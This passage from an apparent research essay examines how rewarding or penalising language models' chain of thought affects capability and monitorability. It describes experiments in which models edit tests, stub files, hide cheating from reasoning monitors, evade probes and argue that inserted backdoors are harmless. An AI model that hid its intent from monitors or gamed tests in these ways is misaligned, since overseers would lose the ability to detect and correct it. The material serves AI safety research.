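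In their coding experiment, Wang and colleagues scored only the program. A model wrote new unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests the program passed. Accuracy on LiveBench rose from 31.3% to 38.8% with a fixed test writer and to 43.2% with the full method. A developer that refuses to reward the chain of thought could still use this version, because the tests run the code and don't use the reasoning behind it.

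Step-level feedback on code can be even more precise. Yang and colleagues also used their BoT-GRPO method to train models to write web apps. A language-model judge, a compiler and a program that flags suspicious code each penalise particular lines, and each penalty fades over the neighbouring lines. This assigns detailed credit within the submitted code without using private reasoning.

### Proofs as submissions

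A written proof allows even more detailed grading. Many theorems have no final answer to check, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, list any faults and give a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. The verifier could therefore earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier,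 rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate.

The model that writes proofs must also assess its own proof in the submission. If the submission follows the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the mark for the quality of the self-assessment. If the self-assessment is otherwise sound (m = 1), the possible rewards include these:

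| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof scores higher by admitting it than by bluffing. The gap is wider in practice than in the table, because a self-assessment that misses an error should also get a lower m.

The verifier's prompt contains only the grading instructions, the problem and the written solution. The meta-verifier's prompt adds the assessment it has to check. Neither prompt includes the scratch reasoning that came before the submission, so the reward passes the swap test. The model's self-assessment also receives a grade, but it is part of the submission. Grading a submission can still change the chain of thought indirectly.

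The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. Much of the performance came from searching at answer time. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then wrote up to 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. In single attempts at 91 easier problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier marked the proofs and may have favoured a model trained to score well with it.

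These results show how far a developer can get without rewarding the scratch reasoning. No comparison run included such a reward, so the results can't rule out that it would have helped.

The project also partly addresses a problem for leading developers, who have no stronger model to act as judge. The verifier and the proof writer started from the same family of models, and repeated checking made up for some of the verifier's weaknesses. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will catch it. The actual improvement must be smaller, because analyses by the same model will miss some of the same errors. The meta-verifier can then discard false alarms, which is easier than finding errors from scratch. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

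Proof assistants such as Lean accept a proof only if every step is valid. A developer can therefore grade a formal proof by whether the proof assistant accepts it, without a judge, provided that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### What grading the reasoning itself added

Two other projects make the reasoning central to the reward. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer medical questions using a search tool. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and then either searches or answers. A language-model judge reads the reasoning, the action and the evidence already retrieved, and marks them against 15 criteria that a medical expert reviewed. The criteria cover whether the model asks a clear clinical question, finds relevant evidence, weighs it, applies it to the patient and reviews its decision.

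| Model (billions of parameters) | Fine-tuned on examples first | No reinforcement learning (%) | Outcome reward only (%) | With step rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | No | 38.6 | 41.0 | 47.8 |
| 1.7 | Yes | 41.0 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| 4 | No | 52.5 | 56.5 | 61.2 |
| 4 | Yes | 54.2 | 57.4 | 59.5 |

Without prior fine-tuning, the full method, including the outcome reward, raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 9.2 points for the smaller model and 8.7 for the larger. The step rewards added 6.8 and 4.7 of those points. They added only 1.1 and 2.1 points if the models had first learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

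Developers who leave reasoning ungraded can still fine-tune on examples. The fairest estimate of their loss is therefore the gap between the best result with step rewards and the best result without them, whether or not the model was fine-tuned first. The gap is 1.8 points for the smaller model (47.8 against 46.0) and 3.8 points for the larger one (61.2 against 57.4). These estimates may still be too high, because no run rewarded only the visible actions.

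The gain was also uneven. More than half of the larger model's 4.7 points came from a single benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Fine-tuning on examples without reinforcement learning reached 57.8% on the same benchmark.

Attaching the marks to the right steps was essential. When Zhang and colleagues combined the checklist marks into one score per attempt, the gain over outcome rewards was at most half a point without fine-tuning, and accuracy fell slightly with fine-tuning. The single score gave early searches credit or blame for how well the model later weighed the evidence.

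Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, rewarded the reasoning that a model writes before its code. They first called the method Posterior-GRPO and later renamed it Consistency-Gated GRPO. To train the scorer, they had a language model write reasoning for coding problems, then produce improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws. The scorer learned to prefer the better version in each pair. During reinforcement learning, its score counts only if the program passes every test:

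R = format + outcome + (reasoning score if the outcome is 1, otherwise 0).

All three terms lie between 0 and 1. A wrong program gets no reward for its reasoning, and a group of correct programs still gives a training signal because their reasoning scores differ. When Fan and colleagues removed the condition that a program must be correct for its reasoning to be rewarded, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated.

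With the condition in place, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% with outcome rewards alone. A maths version gained 3.5 points on average, but 2.2 of those points came from solving two more AIME problems out of 30.

The most useful comparison for estimating the forgone gain involves a reward that looks only at the program. It gives 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for code that doesn't compile. After 400 training steps, the model scored as follows on LiveCodeBench:

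| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.1 |
| Graded program results | 24.1 |
| Outcome and reasoning (ReCode) | 25.3 |
| Graded program results and reasoning | 27.1 |

Grading the reasoning raised the share of correct solutions by 3.0 percentage points over a reward that a developer could use without grading it. The increase was from 40 to 45 correct solutions out of 166, so it could easily be chance.

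The condition protects accuracy but not candour. In the BuildTool case, both cheats pass the tests, so both would receive a reasoning score. With the illustrative ratings of 0.4 for the candid cheat and 0.7 for the bland one, and leaving out the format term, they would earn 1.4 and 1.7, so the cheat whose reasoning concealed the intent would earn more.

### How much of the gain a developer can recover

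The methods differ in what the scorer reads, and therefore in whether a developer who leaves reasoning ungraded could use them.

| Method | What the scorer reads | Under the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, proofs | Written proof and self-assessment | Allowed |
| Yang and colleagues, web apps | Submitted code | Allowed |
| Wang and colleagues, coding | Test results | Allowed |
| Hao and colleagues, phone tasks | Screenshots and actions, with the raw response as context | Allowed only without the raw response |
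| Wang and colleagues, desktop tasks and text game | Actions, their results and reasoning | Forbidden, but could use actions and results alone |
| Zhang and colleagues, medicine | Reasoning, actions and retrieved evidence | Forbidden |
| Fan and colleagues, coding | Reasoning, if the program passes | Forbidden |

For proofs, a developer can grade everything that matters from the submission. For phone and desktop agents, a developer should be able to recover most of StainFlow's gain of 6 to 8 points, because the screen shows evidence of progress. In medicine and coding, the best recipe that graded reasoning still scored about 2 to 4 points higher than the best permitted recipe the researchers tried. The agent, medical and coding models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and no study ran the same judge with and without access to the reasoning. Grading visible work instead probably recovers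 most of the gain, but nobody has directly measured how much.

Developers could also move some of the remainder into the submission. A medical model's search queries already show whether it asked a clear question and looked for relevant evidence. A developer could also require a written justification with citations before the answer, and grade how well it weighs the evidence and applies it to the patient. A coding model could submit a short plan before its program. Because the model writes the plan first, a better plan can directly improve the code, much as better reasoning would, while the hidden reasoning stays ungraded.

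Progress that doesn't appear in the submission is harder to reward. A model may reason for tens of thousands of words, find the key idea and still run out of space before it has anything to submit. A grader of visible work would give that attempt the same score as one that made no progress. Asking for an honest account of partial results, as Shao and colleagues do for proofs, helps only if the model can identify those results and has room to write them down.

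A grade on the submission also can't show which private thought led to it. Sampling completions, as VinePPO does, could help identify that thought, but it takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long.

Finally, the developer can't directly reward concise reasoning. ReCode's model wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the model trained only on outcomes, while solving more problems. Without a reward on the reasoning, a developer may have to pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

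## The experiment that penalised flagged reasoning

In theory, ReCode's reward is higher for a cheat whose reasoning conceals the intent. Baker and colleagues tested whether a model learns to conceal its cheating when doing so increases its reward. Their experiment, which OpenAI published in March 2025, is the main reason some developers refuse to reward reasoning at all. Penalising flagged reasoning had a drawback, but it also led the model to solve more tasks honestly.

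### How much the reasoning helped a monitor

Baker and colleagues first measured how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor detect cheating. They prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor the training of OpenAI's then most advanced reasoning model. Scoring a monitor requires knowing which attempts really involved cheating, and that is usually hard to establish. In this run, the researchers could score the monitor on two tricks that had become widespread, exiting early and skipping tests, because a simple text search could find both in hindsight.

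In the table below, recall is the share of the cheating that a monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that the text search confirmed.

| Monitor | What it read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
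| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

GPT-4o missed 40% of the cheating without the reasoning and 5% with it. It also caught cheats that worked on only one task, such as copying a reference solution that staff had left in the files by mistake. These detections lower its measured precision because the text search covered only the two common tricks.

The smaller GPT-4o-mini did far worse with access to the reasoning than GPT-4o did without it. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, so Baker and colleagues suspect that it had more trouble with the long prompt than with making the judgement.

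The 35-point gap might shrink with more effort, because Baker and colleagues used the first prompt they tried. In the two misses they show, the monitor noticed the trick but excused it, once because the model had also written some working code. A stricter prompt might help a monitor that sees only actions at least as much as one that also reads the chain of thought. But both tricks were fairly easy to see in the code, and OpenAI expects the gap to widen as models' actions become more complex. For example, it would be very hard to find one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code without reading the model's chain of thought.

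### What the penalty did

Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's output part of the reward. They trained a less capable model on the same kind of coding task. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

In the baseline run, the model earned reward whenever the tests passed. It soon learned that editing the tests was easier than fixing the code, and its rate of cheating rose steadily. By halfway through training, the same monitor caught almost every cheat because the model had become more explicit about what it was doing.

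In the penalised run, a flag from the monitor cancelled the reward. Throughout training, the model solved more tasks honestly than the baseline did, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero. In a typical example, the model considers several plausible causes of the fault, as in ordinary debugging, and then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

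A penalised model can cheat less often than the baseline model but go undetected more often. Suppose the baseline model cheats on 60% of tasks and the monitor catches 97% of those cheats, while the penalised model cheats on 30% and the monitor catches 2%. The baseline model then cheats undetected on 1.8% of tasks and the penalised model on 29.4%.

Those numbers are illustrative, because Baker and colleagues show the results only as curves. OpenAI describes the gain as a "small improvement to capabilities". The best-known experiment on grading reasoning therefore gives no figure for what developers lose by not grading it.

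### Selecting attempts with the same monitor

To make the comparison fair, Baker and colleagues let the baseline model use the monitor at answer time too. Both models could try each task up to 32 times, stopping once the monitor accepted an attempt.

Selection and training both favour attempts that the monitor accepts, but training can also change the mix of those attempts. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are honest successes, 10% are honest failures, 58% are open cheats and 2% are hidden cheats. If the monitor rejects all the open cheats and nothing else, 71% of accepted attempts are honest successes, 24% are honest failures and 5% are hidden cheats. Selection keeps the original ratio of fifteen honest successes to every hidden cheat. Training can raise or lower that ratio, depending on which kind of attempt is easier to learn and earns more reward.

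Early in training, the penalised model still solved more tasks honestly than the baseline model did with selection, and it cheated no more often. So the penalty produced a gain that filtering attempts with the monitor afterwards could not. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's hidden cheating began to rise quickly, while cheating stayed rare among the baseline model's accepted attempts.

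By the middle of training, however, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the baseline model's attempts. For that to happen half the time, it must reject about 98% of attempts, assuming they are independent. A model that openly cheats that often has almost stopped trying to do the task, so few honest attempts are left to select. Leaving the reasoning ungraded did not prevent this, but it kept the failure visible, so a developer would know that the tests needed fixing.

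### Why the gain came before the hiding

A toy model of training suggests why the penalty helped first and failed later. Suppose that once the penalty has driven out open cheating, 98% of attempts are honest and 2% are hidden cheats. A hidden cheat nearly always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only when the model can solve the task. Each update therefore shifts the odds a little towards hidden cheating. If each update raises those odds by 5%, then after t updates they are

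odds(t) = (2/98) × 1.05^t.

Hidden cheats make up 13% of attempts after 40 updates, 50% after 80 and 88% after 120. The penalty seems to work for a while, but then hidden cheats quickly become the majority. Hidden cheating didn't reach that level in the real model, perhaps because the model was also getting better at the tasks, so honest attempts earned reward more often.

The timing depends on how common hidden cheats are at the start. If they begin at 0.2% of attempts instead of 2%, they take about 127 updates to reach 50%. A developer can't easily measure something that rare, so the timing is hard to predict.

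### The same result in other models and tasks

Baker and colleagues worked with a private model on OpenAI's own systems, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reproduces the effect with open models. The researchers rewarded models jointly for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that checked their reasoning. One environment had basic programming problems that the model could solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, only cheating earned any reward. In both, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

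The programming problems are a more informative test than Largest Island because the models could earn the reward honestly. On Largest Island, a model could earn the reward only by cheating, so hiding the cheating was the only behaviour that training could reinforce.

The paper also reports that linear probes still detected the cheating after the models had learned to fool the monitor. These simple classifiers read a model's internal activations instead of its text, so they could find evidence that had disappeared from the written reasoning.

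Hiding can also spread to tasks where nobody penalised it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, cited in Zhou and Tao's *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), found such spread even when the penalty applied only to a model's outputs. In experiments of this kind, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked hints. Training rewarded them for exploiting the hints and penalised them for revealing it. After training on three kinds of question, they often exploited hints and hid it on a fourth kind and on medical questions, neither of which they had trained on.

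The transfer was weaker when the hints no longer had the special formatting used in training, and it didn't appear in some combinations of tasks. The models could follow a hint without written reasoning, so these experiments don't show whether hiding would spread to cheats that require planning. But if hiding spreads even sometimes, a developer who penalises reasoning only in coding tasks can't assume that the model will hide its reasoning only in those tasks.

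### Whether a developer could stop in time

Since the penalty helped at first, a developer might use it and stop before hiding begins. Baker and colleagues agree that with a measure of true cheating for every environment, they could stop early and keep a more capable model that was equally safe. They had such a measure in the experiment only because they had built the tasks around a cheat that a program could detect.

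Without one, the developer sees only how often the monitor raises a flag. Ignoring false alarms,

share of attempts flagged = share that cheat × recall.

Flags become rare both when a model stops cheating and when it learns to hide its cheating. If the monitor flags 1% of attempts, the model may be cheating on 1% of attempts and getting caught every time, or cheating on 50% and getting caught 2% of the time.

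Zhou and Tao show how badly this can mislead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems, each with one visible test and several hidden ones. The model could cheat by writing a program that only returned the visible test's expected answer, so they counted any program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one as cheating.

Their penalties depended on how early the model settled on its answer. They cut the reasoning short, had the model answer from that point, and checked whether that matched its final answer. One penalty used a single cut a quarter of the way through, and the other averaged over five cuts. A high score meant the model had settled early, as it would if it were copying an answer instead of working one out.

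| Penalty | Runs | Median score at the end | Share of attempts that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 3 | 0 in every run | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% |
| One cut | 3 | 0 in every run | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% |
| None | 1 | 1 | 98.4% |

The runs in each row differed only in their random seed. One run with a median score of zero cheated in 9% of attempts, and another cheated in 94%. The average score was no better as a guide. With one cut, the run that cheated most averaged 0.02, while the other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15. In the runs that cheated often, the model had learned to keep its score low while still cheating.

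They also tried a probe as a penalty, but its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. This was because they had validated the probe at one position in the text, but the training code read it at another, where it detected nothing. All three runs with this penalty ended with the model cheating in more than 95% of attempts.

These scores don't come from a language model reading the reasoning, and three runs per penalty are too few to rank the methods. But the variation between runs is a serious problem for early stopping, because a stopping point that is safe in one run may not be safe in the next. Cheating took over between steps 28 and 96 in six of the nine penalised runs, and had not taken over by step 120 in the other three.

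Checking behaviour directly is a better way to decide when to stop. If staff examine 200 random attempts at each stage of training and the model secretly cheats in 2% of attempts, each sample has a 98% chance of including at least one cheat. But staff must recognise the cheat from the work alone, and some cheats in OpenAI's frontier run were elaborate. In one, the model replaced part of a data-analysis library with a stub, then deleted and stubbed 19 other files until the tests passed. If staff could check every attempt easily and reliably, they could base the reward on those checks and would not need the penalty.

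A probe not used in training could provide a warning using fewer resources. The ICML result suggests that it might keep working after the written reasoning stops being informative, which makes early stopping more plausible than it was in March 2025. However, both environments in that paper had known cheats, so it is unclear whether a probe would catch one that nobody had anticipated.

Developers would also have to keep the probe out of the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a model whenever a probe detected cheating. The model first exploited the probe's existing blind spots, then changed its internal representations so that the probe detected less. A more specialised probe, trained on cheats from three earlier runs, prevented cheating completely when they repeated those runs. In new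 runs it still suppressed cheating, but the model's representations shifted away from the probe.

If hiding begins a quarter of the way through training, a developer who stops there has to give up the other three quarters or continue without the penalty. Baker and colleagues compared a permanent penalty, no penalty and selection by the monitor, so their results don't show whether the gain from a brief penalty would last. They also don't show whether hiding begins at the same time in every kind of task. If it doesn't, a developer can't use a measure of cheating in code to decide when to stop for other tasks.

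### The case for paying the tax

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept the monitorability tax and avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. For some purposes, there are good alternatives to grading reasoning. For example, a developer who wants to show users inoffensive reasoning can have a separate model summarise it. But Baker and colleagues suspect that there may be no alternative that gives the same gains in capability.

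In the paper's worst case, a model learns to hide its intent completely, and developers have to rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring activations and outputs, as they did before reasoning models existed. In the frontier run, that would have meant recall of about 60% instead of 95%. The result could also be worse than having no reasoning to read, because harmless-looking reasoning can lead a monitor to pass code it would otherwise have flagged.

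In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi generalises the advice, arguing that developers should train on results and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show that training on that signal always leads models to hide misbehaviour. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, some models trained against deception detectors that read their activations became deceptive, while others remained honest. According to Zhou and Tao, these models were honest when the penalties for detected deception and for drifting from the original model were both high enough. A developer would still need a way to tell whether a model had become deceptive.

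### Simple cheats and a monitor that couldn't see them

Hiding was unusually easy in this experiment, partly because editing a test takes little planning, so the model could carry out the plan without mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues note that complex cheats may be much harder to hide, because the model may have to reason about them explicitly. They expect this difficulty to shrink as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. They also found that monitors of reasoning are generally worse at catching simple tricks, such as special formatting that fools a reward model, than cheats that need deliberate thought.

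The monitor also couldn't see the edits, so its near-zero recall is weak evidence of how a full monitor would have performed. It doesn't follow that a developer could safely penalise cheating by showing the monitor the edits.

Wong and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote no chain of thought, so their monitors judged only its outputs or activations. In the coding tasks, the model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. They ran each experiment ten times with different seeds. When they used a large language model as the judge and penalised whatever it flagged as cheating, the model still ended up cheating in most runs. Surface features that made the judge more lenient became more common during training.

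A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, and a model that learns the pattern can cheat in ways the monitor usually misses.

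Training on easier problems and using monitors with less predictable errors both reduced cheating. In two other settings, medical chat and writing biographies, some of the improved designs kept cheating at the level seen before training. Frequent or heavy penalties also suppressed cheating, but they were more likely to teach evasion.

A penalty on outputs passes the swap test, so developers who leave reasoning ungraded may use these designs. A model that fools a monitor of its outputs may still reveal this in its reasoning. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against an output monitor can also make the reasoning look safer than it is.

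### What the penalty has in common with step rewards

Baker and colleagues describe their penalty as a form of process supervision, but it differs from the step rewards that raised accuracy in maths because it did not show the model which steps of a failed attempt were sound, as a PRM can. The penalty took away the reward for attempts in which the model admitted to cheating, but the tests still rewarded cheating, so the model had a direct incentive to cheat without admitting it.

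A PRM creates the same incentive only if the model can gain from a step that the PRM would mark down. In the BuildTool example, a PRM would favour the cheat with bland reasoning, so this is a real danger for coding tasks with weak tests. On a maths problem with a reliable answer key, a model has much less to hide. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against penalising admissions of cheating, but much weaker evidence against rewarding correct steps. Whether a reward conflicts with honest reasoning matters more than whether it counts as process supervision.

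The penalty improved the model in an unusual way, by reducing the reward for cheating, which partly corrected a faulty outcome reward. A developer could have corrected it fully by restoring the original tests before scoring each attempt. Baker and colleagues already ran those tests to count the cheats. A reward based on them wouldn't depend on the reasoning, so developers may give up almost nothing in this environment by not penalising flagged reasoning.

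Wong and colleagues' results support this. The models they trained with a simple penalty from a language-model judge were only slightly better at coding than before training, and far worse than models trained with the loophole closed. But developers can only close a loophole they know about, and in OpenAI's frontier run the monitor helped staff find the loopholes because the model still described them in its reasoning.

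## Which rewards on reasoning damage monitoring and which do not

If the danger of a reward depends on whether it conflicts with honest reasoning, a developer might be able to grade some kinds of reasoning safely, but would need to know which kinds before training starts.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to tell in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), a paper that the blog post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* draws on. They split the reward into two parts:

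R = R_out(y) + R_CoT(c),

where y is the submitted work and c is the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation that a model carries out, because a good result takes real work. The CoT reward shapes only the text. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that text and computation match at first, since current models tend to write down the critical steps of a hard problem. They then ask whether the two rewards would pull them apart.

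| Relation | Definition | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | No text that earns a high CoT reward can describe the computation that earns a high output reward | Worse |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns a high CoT reward and also describes that computation accurately | None |
| Aligned | Writing text that earns a high CoT reward makes the model do computation that raises the output reward | Better |

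A reward for writing all reasoning in capital letters is orthogonal to the reward for passing tests, because a model can earn both while still writing in its reasoning that it will hack the tests.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, a model inserts a backdoor into code, and a monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, a model tracks a sequence of coin flips and reports the final state, and the monitor looks for reasoning about coins. One in-conflict reward was a length penalty on the coin task. Suppose a coin starts on heads and someone turns it over three times. A model might normally write a sentence for each turn, but a steep length penalty could reduce this to "H T H T". The model still works out the answer in its text, but a reader who sees only those letters can't tell that they refer to a coin.

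Monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. The in-conflict rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why researchers found no hiding in some earlier experiments that gave models a reason to hide their reasoning. The prediction that aligned rewards improve monitoring has less support, because monitorability stayed high under them but was not shown to improve.

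The categories are hard to apply. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model could solve many of the tasks honestly, and harmless reasoning that described an honest solution would have earned both rewards. Under a literal reading of the definitions, the penalty was therefore orthogonal, but the model still learned to hide its intent. The definitions work only if "the computation that earns a high output reward" means the one that training is likely to find, which a developer has to guess.

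The framework also covers only computation the model does in its chain of thought, so it makes no prediction about cheats that need no written reasoning.

### Where four common rewards fall

| Reward on the reasoning | Likely relation to the task reward | Basis for this | What could change it (inferred from the definitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM for correct steps | Aligned | Kaufmann and colleagues link process supervision to this category | Weak tests could put it in conflict |
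| Length penalty | In conflict on the coin task | Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment | Orthogonal if the model can cut only padding |
| Reward for readable text | Roughly orthogonal | A tentative suggestion in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* | In conflict if the most useful reasoning is hard to express in plain language |
| Penalty for suspicious reasoning | In conflict when cheating pays | Kaufmann and colleagues' main example | Orthogonal if no cheat can earn the reward |

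A PRM can only score whether a step looks correct. On maths problems with a reliable answer key, this limitation mostly reduces accuracy. The model that split its steps to get a higher score from VPPO's PRM had nothing to conceal, and its reasoning was probably as easy to monitor as before. But when the tests for a coding task are weak, a PRM can favour cheats with bland reasoning. A developer who trains on maths and code together could therefore have a PRM that is aligned on the maths tasks and in conflict on the coding tasks with weak tests.

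The relation between a penalty and the task reward may also depend on what the monitor can see. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip backdoors into code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. Reasoning no longer improved its success rate when it had to get past both monitors at once. This is encouraging, but it is only one result, from a model that is now old.

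### What pressure on length and readability does to the text

Bakker and Anwar measured the damage from a fairly gentle length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The penalty applied only when all eight attempts at a question were correct. An attempt of median length or less lost nothing, the longest attempt lost its whole reward of 1, and those in between lost

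(length − median) / (longest − median).

When the median length was 1,000 tokens and the maximum was 2,000, an attempt of 1,500 tokens lost half a point. A language-model judge then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether an unaided person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two.

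| Test questions | Before the penalty | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

These losses are small, but they hadn't levelled off when training stopped. They fit the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

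*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with three different limits on response length. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although the looser limit gave slightly better accuracy. They suggest that a looser limit encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning. A limit differs from a penalty because a model that stays under it gains nothing by being briefer still. Their measure is also different, since it tests whether the reasoning reveals the influence of a hint in the prompt. Both results could be right if monitoring suffers when a model leaves out steps and also when it buries them in repetition.

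Rewarding a model directly for longer reasoning doesn't make it much easier to monitor. When Bakker and Anwar rewarded a model for every token of reasoning, its reasoning became more than four times as long, but a monitor's recall rose only from 1.4% to 3.9%.

Readability rewards are limited in a different way because they don't correct reasoning that is clear but omits what matters. Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with loopholes, using only the outcome reward. On two of the three tasks, the reasoning ended up with a perfect 4.0 for legibility but only 0.8 and 1.0 for coverage, so a readability reward would have had nothing left to improve. Such a reward would be more useful against the drift away from legible English that Korbak and colleagues expect from long training on outcome rewards.

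### How grading the output spills over

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if the developer never bases rewards on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) identifies two mechanisms. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both.

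An earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), shows the effect in a 4-billion-parameter model. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, then give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the explanation, but in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning too. Training might have just made the word less likely everywhere, so they also tried a less mechanical penalty.

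This second test used the Largest Island task, which the model could pass only by reading the answer from the checking program or changing that program. A language model judged the short explanations that accompanied the model's commands, without access to the commands or the reasoning, and penalised any explanation that showed the model was reading the checker. Mentions of reading the checker became rarer in both the explanations and the reasoning. In one attempt, the model read the code and, in the same turn, wrote that it couldn't see it.

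The penalty also reduced the share of tasks the model passed from 93.8% to 82.6%. In one run that lasted four times as long, the model reached 87% but admitted even less in its reasoning, so more training may recover part of the lost performance.

The second mechanism has a neat mathematical form. In the simplest training algorithm, the update from one attempt is

(r_task + r_pen) × [∇ log p(c | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, c)],

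where x is the prompt, r_task is the task reward and r_pen is the penalty. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would make a text more likely. The penalty multiplies the term for the reasoning c, although the judge read only the output y. In the comments on the research note, one of its authors proposes removing it from that term:

r_task × ∇ log p(c | x) + (r_task + r_pen) × ∇ log p(y | x, c).

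Suppose an attempt solves the task (+1) but its explanation reveals cheating (−1). The ordinary update uses the total, which is 0, so the candid reasoning gets no reinforcement. The modified update gives the reasoning +1 and the output 0.

To deal with the shared weights, the researchers trained two models together, one to reason and one to write the output. This sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs. In the checker task, the two-model runs took 30% longer, and the researchers put the upper limit at twice the usual compute.

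The ICLR paper reports that its two mitigations, one for each mechanism, achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training, so a developer can improve monitorability without losing task performance, or improve task performance without losing monitorability. If this holds in larger models, the mitigations protect monitorability with little loss of capability. A developer who leaves reasoning ungraded can use them, because they don't base any reward on the chain of thought.

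The evidence for spillover comes mostly from artificial settings. A commenter on the research note pointed out that the cheat needed little or no reasoning, the model could not succeed honestly, and the judge was almost grading the process. Spillover may also be weaker in models that treat their reasoning and their output as different kinds of text. OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to treat its chain of thought as a private space where it can't be punished. The 4-billion-parameter model may not have learned that distinction well.

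### What outcome rewards do on their own

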